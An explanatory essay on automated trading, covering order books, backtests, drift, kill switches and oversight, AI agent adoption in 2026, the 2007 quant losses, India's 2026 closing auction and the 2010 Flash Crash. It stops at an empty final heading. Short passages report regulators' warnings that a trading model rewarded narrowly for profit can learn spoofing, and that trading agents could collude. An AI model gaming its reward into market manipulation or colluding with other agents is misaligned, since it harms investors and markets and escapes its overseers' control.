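# How automated trading systems fail, and how they are overseen, from fixed rules to machine-learning agents

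## How automated trading systems make decisions and who watches them

Automated trading systems are computer programs that decide on and send orders to buy or sell shares, bonds, currencies and other assets, with little or no human action on each order. Algorithmic trading is a broader term for any trading in which a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. It includes programs that only decide when to send a fund manager's purchase, as well as programs that also choose which share to buy and how much of it. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body for wholesale markets, reports that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions.

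Automated trading systems make decisions in different ways, which affects how they fail. For example, a fund's system might have to decide whether to buy a share that has dropped to $95 after trading around $100 for a month.

### Orders, order books and liquidity

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something. A limit order carries a worst acceptable price ("buy 600 shares at $95.20 or less") and waits if nobody will trade at that price. A market order names no price and trades at once against whatever is on offer. The exchange keeps the waiting orders in an order book, a list sorted by price. After the fall, the book for this share might look like this:

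| Buyers offer | Shares | Sellers ask | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95.00 | 300 | $95.10 | 200 |
| $94.90 | 400 | $95.20 | 300 |
| $94.70 | 600 | $95.50 | 500 |

The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, here 10 cents. A market order for 600 shares would take 200 at $95.10, 300 at $95.20 and the last 100 at $95.50, for an average of about $95.22. The purchase would itself push the price up. Liquidity is how easily someone can trade a given amount quickly without moving the price much. If sellers had been offering 5,000 shares at $95.10, the whole order would have gone through at that price.

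Much of the liquidity in a market comes from market makers, firms that post both buying and selling prices and earn the spread between them. They can pull their orders at any time, leaving fewer orders for others to trade against. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, argues that better price forecasts let market makers quote narrower spreads and stay active in volatile periods when human traders might have withdrawn.

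### From signal to exchange

An order starts with a signal, a piece of data that suggests a trade, which here is the 5% fall. FMSB describes the steps that follow in a currency dealer's system, and they are much the same for a share purchase. Models turn the signals into a price forecast, compare the firm's existing positions with the risk it is willing to carry, and estimate what the trade will cost. The system then calculates how many shares to buy. If the fund allows 2% of a $3 million portfolio in any one share, it can spend $60,000. That buys about 630 shares at $95.10, which the system rounds down to 600.

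An execution algorithm then decides how, where and when to trade. It may split the 600 shares into six orders of 100 to avoid using up the best-priced orders in the book and trading at worse prices, and send each one to the venue with the best conditions at that moment. A common method is to spread the orders over the day in proportion to expected trading volume, aiming for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP).

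Before any piece of the order reaches the market, it must pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can stop it. These typically include a maximum order size, a limit on the total position, and a price collar, which rejects orders priced too far from the current market. Suppose a bug passes the $60,000 budget along as a number of shares, so the system tries to buy 60,000 shares for about $5.7 million. That order exceeds a size limit of 5,000 shares, so a hard block would stop it, but a user could dismiss a soft warning. FMSB emphasizes that these controls sit outside any AI component, so they limit the damage whatever the model produces.

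These checks cap an order's size and price but do not test whether buying is a good idea. An order for 600 shares at a sensible price passes every check even if the reasoning behind it has been out of date for a year. At the exchange, software matches the order with waiting sellers and reports the trade back. Clearing and settlement then move the cash and the shares.

### A written rule, a learned model and a language-model agent

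The simplest system applies a rule that a person wrote, such as buying when the price closes at least 5% below its average of the past 20 days and selling when it returns to that average. If the average is $100, the system buys when the price closes at $95 or lower. The 5% and the 20 days are parameters, numbers that control the rule and stay fixed until someone changes them. Anyone who has the rule and the price history can work out what the system will do. The rule doesn't take into account why the price fell, so the system buys whether a large holder sold to raise cash or someone discovered a fraud.

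In a learned model, developers fit the parameters to data instead of writing them by hand. They might collect 50,000 past price falls and record the size of each fall, the trading volume, the movement of the wider market and the return over the following week. Software then adjusts the parameters until the model's forecasts are as close as possible to those returns. Given today's fall, the model might forecast a return of +0.4% over the next week. A written rule usually determines whether to place an order, such as buying if the forecast exceeds the cost of trading by some margin. According to FMSB, the most commonly cited use of AI in trading is to supply an input like this to a larger conventional system.

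Other learned models output the action itself. In reinforcement learning, developers define a reward, such as profit after costs, and training adjusts the model's parameters by trial and error to favour actions that earned more of it. For the $95 share, such a model returns "buy 100 now", with no forecast to inspect. Its behaviour depends heavily on the reward. The AFM warns that a model rewarded too narrowly for profit or cheap execution can learn spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others about supply and demand, even if nobody intended it.

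A language-model agent works from text. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, defines AI agents as language models with access to external tools, such as those that run code, use the internet or perform trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop in which the agent takes in market information, retrieves stored notes on earlier decisions, reasons its way to an action, sends the order, and records the outcome in its memory. Its instructions might be as loose as "buy sound companies after the market overreacts". Given the fall to $95, the agent searches the news, finds that the company has lost its largest customer, looks up how much revenue that customer brought in, and writes a paragraph that ends in "hold", though slightly different news might have led it to "buy 600".

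The agent can consider reasons that the 5% rule doesn't include, but nobody can use a formula to compute its answer in advance, and the paragraph it writes may not accurately record what produced the order. Xia and colleagues note that faithful explanations need structured decision logs and inputs tied to actual observations.

A language model can also have a much more limited role. In FMSB's currency example, language models turn news and analyst reports into a sentiment score, several steps away from any order, because they are too slow to be used closer to it. The score is an input to the trading system and does not make that system a language-model agent.

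### Backtests

Before using real money, developers usually run a backtest, a trial of the strategy on past market data. To test a written rule that buys after every 5% fall, they would replay ten years of prices, simulate the trades, and add up the gains and losses.

A backtest can easily make a strategy look better than it is. A developer who tries thresholds from 2% to 10% and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck, so the developer should choose the threshold using earlier years and test it on later ones. Trading costs matter just as much. The midpoint between the best prices in the order book above is $95.05, and the 600-share market order paid about 0.18% more than that. If the average rebound after a fall is 0.3%, a backtest that assumes purchases at the midpoint ignores a cost equal to more than half of the profit, before counting the cost of selling. A database that lists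 only companies still trading today adds survivorship bias, because it leaves out falls that ended in bankruptcy, where buying after the fall would have lost money.

Research on trading agents covers these points unevenly. Xia and colleagues found reports of time-ordered data splits for 50 of the 80 systems they examined most closely, controls for survivorship bias for 48, and explicit trading costs for 47. Language models add a further difficulty because their training text may cover the test period and so include the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

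### Drift and nondeterminism

Drift is a change in the market, or in the system's surroundings, that makes earlier settings or training wrong. Suppose a 5% fall was rare in the backtest years and usually reversed within a week. Then markets become more turbulent, and falls of that size happen every month and often continue. The unchanged rule still buys at 5% below the average, but in conditions its developer never tested.

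Freezing a learned model's parameters does not protect against this. The model that forecast +0.4% was fitted to years in which falls tended to reverse, and it will keep forecasting +0.4% for the same inputs after that pattern has gone. A language-model agent has the same weakness because what it learned in training can go out of date. It is also exposed through its tools, for example if a news provider changes what its feed contains.

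A system is nondeterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input. Given the same price, news story and instructions twice, the agent may answer "buy" once and "hold" once, partly because the software chooses each next word with some randomness. The written rule always gives the same answer, and a forecasting model with frozen parameters normally does too. Nondeterminism is separate from disagreement between different models. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that under identical instructions Claude mostly bet on rising prices while Gemini readily bet on falling ones. That difference between the two products would exist even if each always gave the same output for the same input.

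A system can suffer from drift and nondeterminism together, and fixing one does not fix the other. A perfectly repeatable agent can return "buy" a hundred times out of a hundred based on a pattern that no longer holds. Replay, which means running a past decision again on the recorded inputs, exposes nondeterminism, but detecting drift requires comparing forecasts with what the market went on to do. FMSB asks firms to do both kinds of check, by making outputs reproducible under equivalent conditions and continuing to measure performance. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that in November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, named reproducibility among the things AI developers struggle to deliver.

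A model that keeps learning after release may respond differently to the same inputs from one day to the next because its parameters have changed. A firm can learn little from replaying a past decision unless it saved the version of the model that made it. The AFM therefore wants firms to document model versions, retraining, changes of objective and human interventions.

### Who watches

Several people and organisations each see a different part of the $95 purchase. The developer writes the code or trains the model and runs the backtest. A trader or portfolio manager is responsible for the strategy and should notice when it buys things it shouldn't. FMSB wants a named person in each of these roles for AI strategies that act in the market, with one owner for the code and a "business owner" for its use and risk. Risk staff set the size and position limits and watch the fund's total exposure,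 ideally without reporting to the trading desk. Compliance staff look for forbidden patterns such as spoofing and keep the records needed to explain an order months later.

The broker that passes on the fund's orders also applies its own limits, since it can lose money if a client's system runs out of control. The exchange sees all its members' orders and can reject them or halt trading. Regulators set rules for all of these firms and investigate when something goes wrong. The AFM holds that market participants remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology.

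Little automated trading involves a person approving each order, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. *Buy-side traders say AI's promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* (Barnes, 2026) reports on a panel of bond traders in Boston. One panelist, Daniel Blonshteyn of JP Morgan's wealth management arm, described a desk that is 80% "zero touch", meaning the system executes incoming trades under rules the desk set beforehand. Trading had quadrupled while the desks had shrunk by half. Blonshteyn said somebody is still responsible for every trade but doesn't have to touch it. That desk had therefore largely taken people out of the loop using plain written rules, with no language model making the decisions.

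The remaining human role is to supervise the system and intervene when necessary. The bluntest tool is a kill switch, which cancels outstanding orders and stops the system from sending more. Eden Simmer, who runs global equity trading at the asset manager Pimco, said in The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say* that the first step in a large volatility event is to shut the machine off and turn to a human. That works only if enough experienced traders remain to take over, and a desk half its former size may not have enough.

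### How far language-model agents had come by 2026

The largest figure, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), is that 52% of the financial firms surveyed had adopted agentic AI. This covers all of a firm's activities, from customer support to software development, and includes the 29% of firms that were only piloting it. Readers could easily mistake it for a measure of trading agents, because the broadcaster CNA reported it alongside a central banker's remarks on trading. About four in ten firms reported using or piloting any kind of AI in trading and portfolio work.

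Figures closer to the market are much smaller. EU securities firms reported 836 uses of AI in ESMA's survey from the third quarter of 2025. Ten were for algorithmic trading and three for high-frequency trading, together under 2%. About 17% of all uses involved agents, and only a tenth of those ran with high autonomy. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, so the survey reflects typical firms better than the handful that do most of the trading, and it was over a year old by the end of 2026. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. That figure includes recommendations, so the share that let AI trade alone was probably lower.

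FMSB wrote in February 2026 that, as far as its members understood, nobody was using generative AI in direct trading. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, likewise said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research, but her source was the FMSB review, so this is not independent confirmation. She also warned that the position could change quickly, and that firms probably cannot expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that by November Breeden's colleague Jonathan Hall, of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. His warning was about what agents might do and is not evidence that many were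 trading.

*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders themselves were less enthusiastic about AI agents that trade, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. On the Boston panel, Masaya Okoshi of Wellington Management said he could not look clients in the eye and tell them ChatGPT had decided how to trade their money. The panel also heard that everyone in trading at Legal & General's asset manager had Claude Code, a programming agent, for building apps and dashboards to support their work.

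Traders have an interest in believing that machines cannot replace them, but some of their bosses were considering whether machines could. *AI could shrink trader roles*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, quotes one decision-maker asking whether a firm might soon prefer eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to ten traders.

Private investors had gone further than the institutions. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes people who run Claude or Codex agents from a laptop. One is a 19-year-old whose agent scans options data, scores the trades it finds and buys the ones that pass his criteria. The trading platform Moomoo opened to agents in April 2026, and its US chief executive estimated that they could execute some 20% of its volume by the end of the year, though he was promoting the service and the number may well be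 too high. A private investor with an agent acts as developer, trader and risk manager, so the broker's controls are the first ones set by someone else.

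## August 2007: hedge fund strategies that had stopped earning what they once did

The written rule in the $95 example buys a share because it has fallen, on the theory that prices tend to partly reverse after a sharp move. Traders call this mean reversion. By 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, private funds that trade on computer models and can borrow heavily, were applying versions of this idea to hundreds or thousands of shares at once. In the second week of August that year, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds suddenly lost money. Press reports put their losses for the month at 5% to 30%.

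Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so outsiders could not look up what had gone wrong. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple mean-reversion strategy on public share prices and used its gains and losses to infer what had happened to the real funds.

### Buying yesterday's losers

Each day the simulated strategy buys the US shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. One formula sets every position:

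wᵢ = −(rᵢ − r̄) / N

Here wᵢ is the position in share i, rᵢ is that share's return yesterday, and r̄ is the average of yesterday's returns across all N shares. The minus sign makes each position a bet against yesterday's move, and a bigger move produces a bigger bet.

Suppose four shares returned +4%, +1%, −2% and −3% yesterday, for an average of zero. With $100 on each side, the strategy shorts $80 of the first share and $20 of the second, and buys $40 of the third and $60 of the fourth. Today the first share falls by 0.5%, the third and fourth rise by 0.5%, and the second doesn't move. The strategy earns 40 cents on the first share and 50 cents on the third and fourth. US margin rules require at least $100 of capital to support these positions, so the day's return on that minimum is 0.9%. If all four shares had risen by the same percentage, the gains and losses would have cancelled out,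 which is why traders call such portfolios market-neutral.

Part of the profit comes from other investors' overreactions, and part is payment for liquidity, since the strategy buys from people in a hurry to sell and sells to people in a hurry to buy. It loses money when the previous day's price moves continue, as they do when somebody sells a large portfolio over several days. Khandani and Lo could therefore use it to detect large liquidations, whether or not it was worth trading.

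### Shrinking returns, growing leverage

In 1995 the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day. The average had fallen to 0.44% by 2000 and was 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007.

The simulated return of 1.38% a day would come to 345% a year, which no fund ever earned this way, and the simulation ignores the cost of trading almost 4,800 stocks daily. The downward trend in returns is more believable, and Khandani and Lo write that many managers and investors had noticed it too. They attribute it to competition, better technology, calmer markets and changes in how exchanges worked. In 1995 most exchanges still quoted prices in steps of 12.5 cents, so some of the early profit probably came from wide gaps between buying and selling prices that later narrowed. Investors kept putting money in as returns fell, and the funds of this general type in one commercial database held over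 $160 billion at the start of 2007.

A fund whose strategy earns less can keep its reported returns up with leverage, which means holding positions larger than its own capital by borrowing. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as purchases plus short sales, divided by capital. A fund with $100 million on each side and $100 million of capital has leverage of 2:1, and with only $25 million of capital it has 8:1. They calculated how much leverage the strategy would have needed each year to match its 1998 return:

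| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 9.0 |

An investor who looked only at such a fund's average returns would have missed the strategy's decline, which would have shown up as higher risk. The standard deviation of the strategy's daily return, a measure of how widely it varies around its average, was 0.84% in 1998 and 0.52% in 2006. With enough leverage to match the 1998 return, the 2006 figure would have been about 2%, more than twice the 1998 level.

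These are the ratios a fund would have needed, but nobody outside the industry knew how much funds had borrowed. Khandani and Lo chose 8:1 for their more realistic simulation because it was roughly the ratio needed in 2006.

### What happened from 7 to 10 August

| Day | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
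| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost a little over a quarter of its capital in three days and regained most of it the next day. A fund that started with $100 and kept the same positions would have had about $73 on Thursday night and $96 on Friday night. If it had halved its positions before Friday's opening, it would have ended with about $84. Many real funds did cut their positions during the week, by choice or because their lenders insisted, and so missed part of the recovery.

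David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo did not accept this as an excuse. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a move of that size should practically never happen, so a run of them means the estimate of normal swings was wrong. A risk model based only on data from calm years will produce a low estimate.

### The unwinding hypothesis

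Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large market-neutral funds closed their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. To do this, a fund has to sell the shares it owns and buy back the ones it has shorted. The shares it sells fall and the ones it buys rise, so every other fund with similar positions loses on both. Those funds then cut their own positions, which pushes prices further in the same directions.

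The pattern of losses fits this well. The main US share index rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in the market cannot explain the first two days. Losses were heavier among several groups of medium-sized companies, where these funds would be expected to trade, because the largest companies offered the strategy too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk. Friday's rebound also suggests that sellers were raising cash, because prices should have stayed where they were if the sellers had known something bad about the companies. In August 1998, when Russia's default set off a crisis among bond-trading hedge funds, the same simulated strategy had shown almost no sign of stress. Khandani and Lo suspect that by 2007 more funds combined bond and share strategies, with more money and more leverage, so trouble in one could force sales in the other.

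The funds could end up with the same positions without copying one another, because their models searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many of the funds used the same commercial risk software. AI trading agents built on the same few language models raise a similar worry.

Khandani and Lo illustrate the danger with a deliberately silly example. Several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one, although the numbers are useless for predicting returns. When one fund closes its positions, all the others lose money, and they would still lose money if they had all chosen the same shares using a clever signal.

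In a follow-up to *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to re-examine the episode. Their simulations pointed to a short burst of unwinding on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. They concluded that market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August, which would have left fewer buyers just as more funds wanted to sell. They had treated the unwinding as over by 10 August in the first paper, but now found signs of it from July until the end of the year.

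None of this identifies a seller. The simulated strategy uses only the previous day's returns, while real funds also used company accounts, earnings forecasts and other signals, and paid trading costs. Khandani and Lo acknowledge that the simulation cannot show whether a sale was forced or a manager chose to be careful. They call their hypotheses tentative and the paper an evolving case study. I trust the general account of crowded selling, which two kinds of data support, much more than any particular story about a mortgage desk that needed cash.

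In the simulation, mean reversion's profits resumed their slow rise after August 2007. The strategy's long decline in returns had given funds a reason to borrow, and that borrowing made a bad week dangerous. Mean-reversion funds took heavy losses again in the Covid-19 sell-off of 2020, when, according to *Quant Bust 2020* (2020), some trend-following funds made money.

### Why slow drift is hard to see

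A fund can fail to notice that its strategy has stopped working. Suppose a strategy earns an average of 0.05% a day after costs, with a standard deviation of 1%. That is about 12.5% a year, which most funds would be glad to have. If the true average then drops to zero, the missing profit is only a twentieth of a typical daily swing, so the days look much as they did before.

The fund could run a one-sided 5% test. It averages the returns over n days and raises an alarm if the result is so low that a healthy strategy would do that badly only 5% of the time. The average of n independent daily returns has a standard deviation of 1%/√n, and the alarm line sits 1.645 of these below 0.05%. To have an even chance of noticing that the edge has gone, the fund needs enough days to bring the line up to zero:

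1.645 × 1% / √n = 0.05%, so n ≈ 1,080 trading days

That is more than four years. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, 1.645 becomes 1.645 + 0.842, and the fund needs about 2,470 days, or nearly ten years. If the edge halves instead of disappearing, both waits become four times as long. Leverage doesn't shorten them, because it multiplies the average return and the swings by the same amount.

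The decline in Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy would have been much easier to detect. Its average return fell from 0.26% a day in 2005 to 0.15% in 2006, with a standard deviation of about 0.5%. The same test would have an even chance of detecting a drop of that size in about 56 trading days. But those returns are before trading costs, which make a real fund's average return much smaller while leaving its daily swings about as large. A real fund's decline would therefore take longer to detect, closer to the ten-year case.

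### Faster signals and their false alarms

A fund gets only one daily return per day, but it gets many other measurements, and some of them can reveal a change sooner.

Suppose, for example, that a fund sends 200 orders a day and expects each to cost 0.02% to trade, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. If the orders are independent, the day's average cost has a standard deviation of about 0.007%, so a rise to 0.04% will probably be visible by the evening. But the orders share the same market conditions, so one hectic day can make all 200 expensive without any lasting change in costs.

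The system's inputs can also change visibly within days, for example if the number of stocks falling by 5% in a day rises from the usual 40 to 200. The fund can't tell from this whether the rule will lose money. Strategies that supply liquidity often earn more when prices swing more widely, so switching the system off might be the wrong response. A fund that watches 100 unrelated inputs, each tested at the 5% level, should also expect about five alarms every time it checks, even if nothing has changed.

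Crowding is harder to measure because funds hide their positions. Khandani and Lo suggest looking at autocorrelation, the correlation between one period's return and the next. When trading is easy, traders should soon compete away any such pattern, so a high positive value suggests that trading has become difficult. They tested this on a natural gas trade resembling one that the hedge fund Amaranth had allegedly built up before it collapsed in September 2006. The 90-day autocorrelation passed its warning level on 18 April 2006, about five months before the collapse. This result is impressive, but it comes from one case chosen afterwards. The measure had also nearly reached that level the previous autumn, when a warning would have come almost a year before the collapse. For share-trading funds, autocorrelation had been rising since 2000, which was a reason to worry but did not help predict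 the week in which trouble would come.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, makes better use of the returns themselves. It keeps a running total of disappointments. For the strategy that should earn 0.05% a day, the daily update might be:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 0.025% − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the day's return and 0.025% is halfway between a healthy average and zero. Returns above 0.025% reduce the total, though never below zero, and lower returns add to it. The fund raises an alarm when the total passes a level it chose in advance. Shortfalls too small to notice on any one day can build up in the total, and the fund doesn't have to guess when the trouble began.

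Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays real ones. At a level of 20%, a standard approximation gives an average wait of about 325 trading days after the edge disappears, and a strategy that still has its edge sets off a false alarm about every 660 days. At 30%, the wait grows to about 615 days and the gap between false alarms to about 1,750. A firm that ran 100 independent strategies at the 20% level would get a false alarm every week or so, and its staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

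Acting on an alarm can also lose money. By Thursday night any sensible monitor would have raised one, but a fund that responded by selling missed Friday's rebound. At 8:1 leverage, a fund that held its positions was also taking a risk, because its lenders might not wait while it found out what was wrong.

### India's closing auction, August 2026

Sometimes market conditions change on a published date. In 2008 the US markets regulator temporarily banned short selling in a list of financial companies that grew to 799 securities (*WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, 2010). A strategy that has to short yesterday's winners could no longer short those shares, and short positions are half of the positions it takes.

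In a newer example, India's markets regulator, SEBI, changed how exchanges set the official closing prices of more than 200 shares from 3 August 2026. The closing price mattered for many algorithms because it also settled derivatives, contracts whose payout depends on the price of a share or an index. Previously, it was the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the last 30 minutes. Under SEBI's *Introduction of Closing Auction Session (CAS) in the Equity Cash Segment* (2026), ordinary trading in these shares stopped at 3:15 pm. The exchange then collected orders and chose the price, within 3% of a reference price, at which the most shares could trade.

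This was a big difference for an algorithm trading contracts on their last day. Under the old method, assuming even volume, two-thirds of the average was already known with ten minutes to go, so a 0.9% price jump lasting those ten minutes would move the settlement price by only 0.3%. In the auction, the same jump in the final price counts in full. In a circular, the country's largest exchange, the National Stock Exchange (NSE), also let algorithms send market orders into the auction, although it rejects them in normal trading.

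Business Today reports that on the first day of trading under India's stock market reform, the Nifty 50, the main index of large Indian companies, closed about 0.8% above its 3:15 pm level. On the second day, when derivatives contracts expired, the gap was still about 0.6%. Index futures hardly moved on either day, so investors had probably not changed their minds about what the companies were worth. "My trading system is broken overnight," Aamodh Kuthethur, an algorithmic options trader, told Shetty and Modak in *India's biggest stock market reform endures a rocky first week of trading*.

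*NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that the exchange's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, blamed algorithms and said traders should retrain them instead of asking SEBI to change the auction. Chauhan's exchange runs the auction, so he had a reason to blame something else.

Goldman Sachs blamed thin liquidity. Many institutions had stayed away from the first sessions, so even modest orders could move the price far. Shetty and Modak add that many high-frequency and other trading firms had stayed out or cut back, and that the gap narrowed sharply later in the week as more firms took part. I find thin liquidity the better explanation because it fits this pattern, but the algorithms may still have contributed. Some of the missing liquidity would normally have come from automated firms that were not ready for the new rules, and firms may have been fixing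 their systems in the same days that they returned, which could also have helped narrow the gap.

Manipulation may also have played a part. ETV Bharat's *No Changes In CAS; Final Approval On NSE IPO Soon* (2026) reports that SEBI issued orders against two entities over it on 19 August, but manipulation by two entities can hardly explain a shortage of trading orders across the market.

The risk of low liquidity in the early sessions was already known. Eleven months earlier, FIA (2025), a derivatives industry association, had urged SEBI to monitor it closely and give firms enough time to adapt. SEBI had been more optimistic. Business Standard's *Sebi proposes new closing auction framework for liquid derivative stocks* (2025) reports that SEBI cited data suggesting that auctions produce a more stable closing price. That may well be true when an auction attracts plenty of orders.

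In late August SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, was still ruling out immediate changes, but the regulator revised the system on 15 October. Tiwari reports in *CAS review* that from 7 December 2026, expiring derivatives will again settle on the average price of the last 30 minutes of ordinary trading. The auction will still set closing share prices, in a shorter session from 3:30 to 3:40 pm. Pandey later acknowledged a "real concern" about traders and about algorithms that rely on past market behaviour, according to NDTV Profit's *SEBI Says CAS Works Technologically, Explains Concern Over Expiry-Day Derivatives*. SEBI will review the arrangement after a year.

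SEBI had published the rules in January, so no firm needed 1,080 days of returns to detect this change. But firms had no history of Indian closing auctions under these rules to backtest on. A trader who took Chauhan's advice and retrained an expiry-day algorithm on the auction prices now has four months of data from a settlement method that is about to end.

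## 6 May 2010: a selling program tied only to trading volume

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5–6% between 2:41 and 2:45 pm New York time, with no news to explain it. They had recovered most of that drop by 3 pm. An automated selling program probably contributed to the episode, which became known as the Flash Crash.

### The order and its one setting

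*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio against further falls. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed. It sold E-mini futures, contracts that gain or lose $50 for every point the S&P 500 share index moves. A seller profits when the index falls, which offsets losses on the shares it owns. The order was for 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, and no trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a day that year.

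At 2:32 pm the company started an execution algorithm, which a trader had picked from a pull-down menu, according to Financial Planning, a trade publication. Such algorithms can take account of time, price and volume, but this one used only volume. It was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly that completed the order.

Tying sales to volume is normally sensible. A seller with 9% of the volume should barely move the price when many people are trading, and the algorithm sells more slowly when trading is light. But the rule uses volume to measure how many contracts other people are willing to buy and keep, and that volume includes trades set off by the algorithm's own sales.

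### How the rule speeds up

Over the previous three days, the E-mini had traded about 6,000 contracts a minute. At that pace, a program selling 9% of the volume would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts, but on 6 May it took about 20 minutes.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose other business stays at 6,000 contracts a minute. In one case, every contract the program sells goes to an investor who keeps it. In the other, short-term traders pass each contract among themselves, so that it changes hands ten times within the minute. If Sₜ is the program's sales in minute t, Vₜ is total volume and m is the number of trades per contract sold:

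Sₜ = 0.09 × Vₜ₋₁ and Vₜ = 6,000 + m × Sₜ

| Minute | Program sells (m = 1) | Total volume (m = 1) | Program sells (m = 10) | Total volume (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 6,540 | 540 | 11,400 |
| 2 | 589 | 6,589 | 1,026 | 16,260 |
| 3 | 593 | 6,593 | 1,463 | 20,634 |
| 5 | 593 | 6,593 | 2,211 | 28,114 |
| 10 | 593 | 6,593 | 3,517 | 41,171 |

With ten trades per contract, the program is selling almost six times as fast by the tenth minute as in the first case, even though no new buyers want to own the contracts. After 13 minutes it has sold about 34,000 contracts, compared with 7,700. The real program sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45. The close match is partly luck, because ten is an arbitrary choice and the market was already busy that day. Above about eleven trades per contract (1 ÷ 0.09), the program's sales would keep accelerating until it had sold the whole order.

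Trading records suggest that much of the volume on 6 May came from traders who could hold few contracts. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, covers every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and classifies 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell rapidly and hold little for long. These accounts made up about 29% of the volume on 6 May but never held a net position above roughly 4,000 contracts. Even together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000, so the two groups could take only a small part of a 75,000-contract order before they had to sell contracts on. Kyle's lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014), argue that this "hot potato" trading raised the volume and so sped up the 9% program.

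Other common measures of liquidity were misleading too. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official about the investigation, said that the E-mini's spread stayed very narrow even while the price was falling fast. The number of buy orders within about 0.1% of the current price had also been stable for most of the afternoon, while buy orders at lower prices were disappearing.

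### From 2:32 to 3:08 pm

At the start of the day, the E-mini's order book held buy orders for about 100,000 contracts. By mid-afternoon, amid worries about Europe, the number had fallen below 50,000.

High-frequency traders and longer-term investors bought the program's first contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that follows the same index. This moved some of the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the share market.

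By 2:40, buy orders for only 15,000 contracts were left. Starting at about 2:42, the E-mini fell nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Near the end of that fall, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and by 2:45:28 buy orders had dropped below 1,050 contracts.

At that moment the exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Stop orders become active when the price reaches a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It reopened with an auction at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to rise. The program kept selling through the recovery because its rule did not depend on price, and it finished at about 2:51.

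Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the E-mini had started to recover. Trading firms told the SEC's investigators that their systems had hit limits on positions, losses or capacity, and that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Many cut back or stopped trading. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman wondered why nobody would spend $25 million on its shares when they were down 23%.

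Some sell orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that firms posted without expecting anyone to trade on them. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a separate paper with the same main title, reports that Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

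### Was the order to blame?

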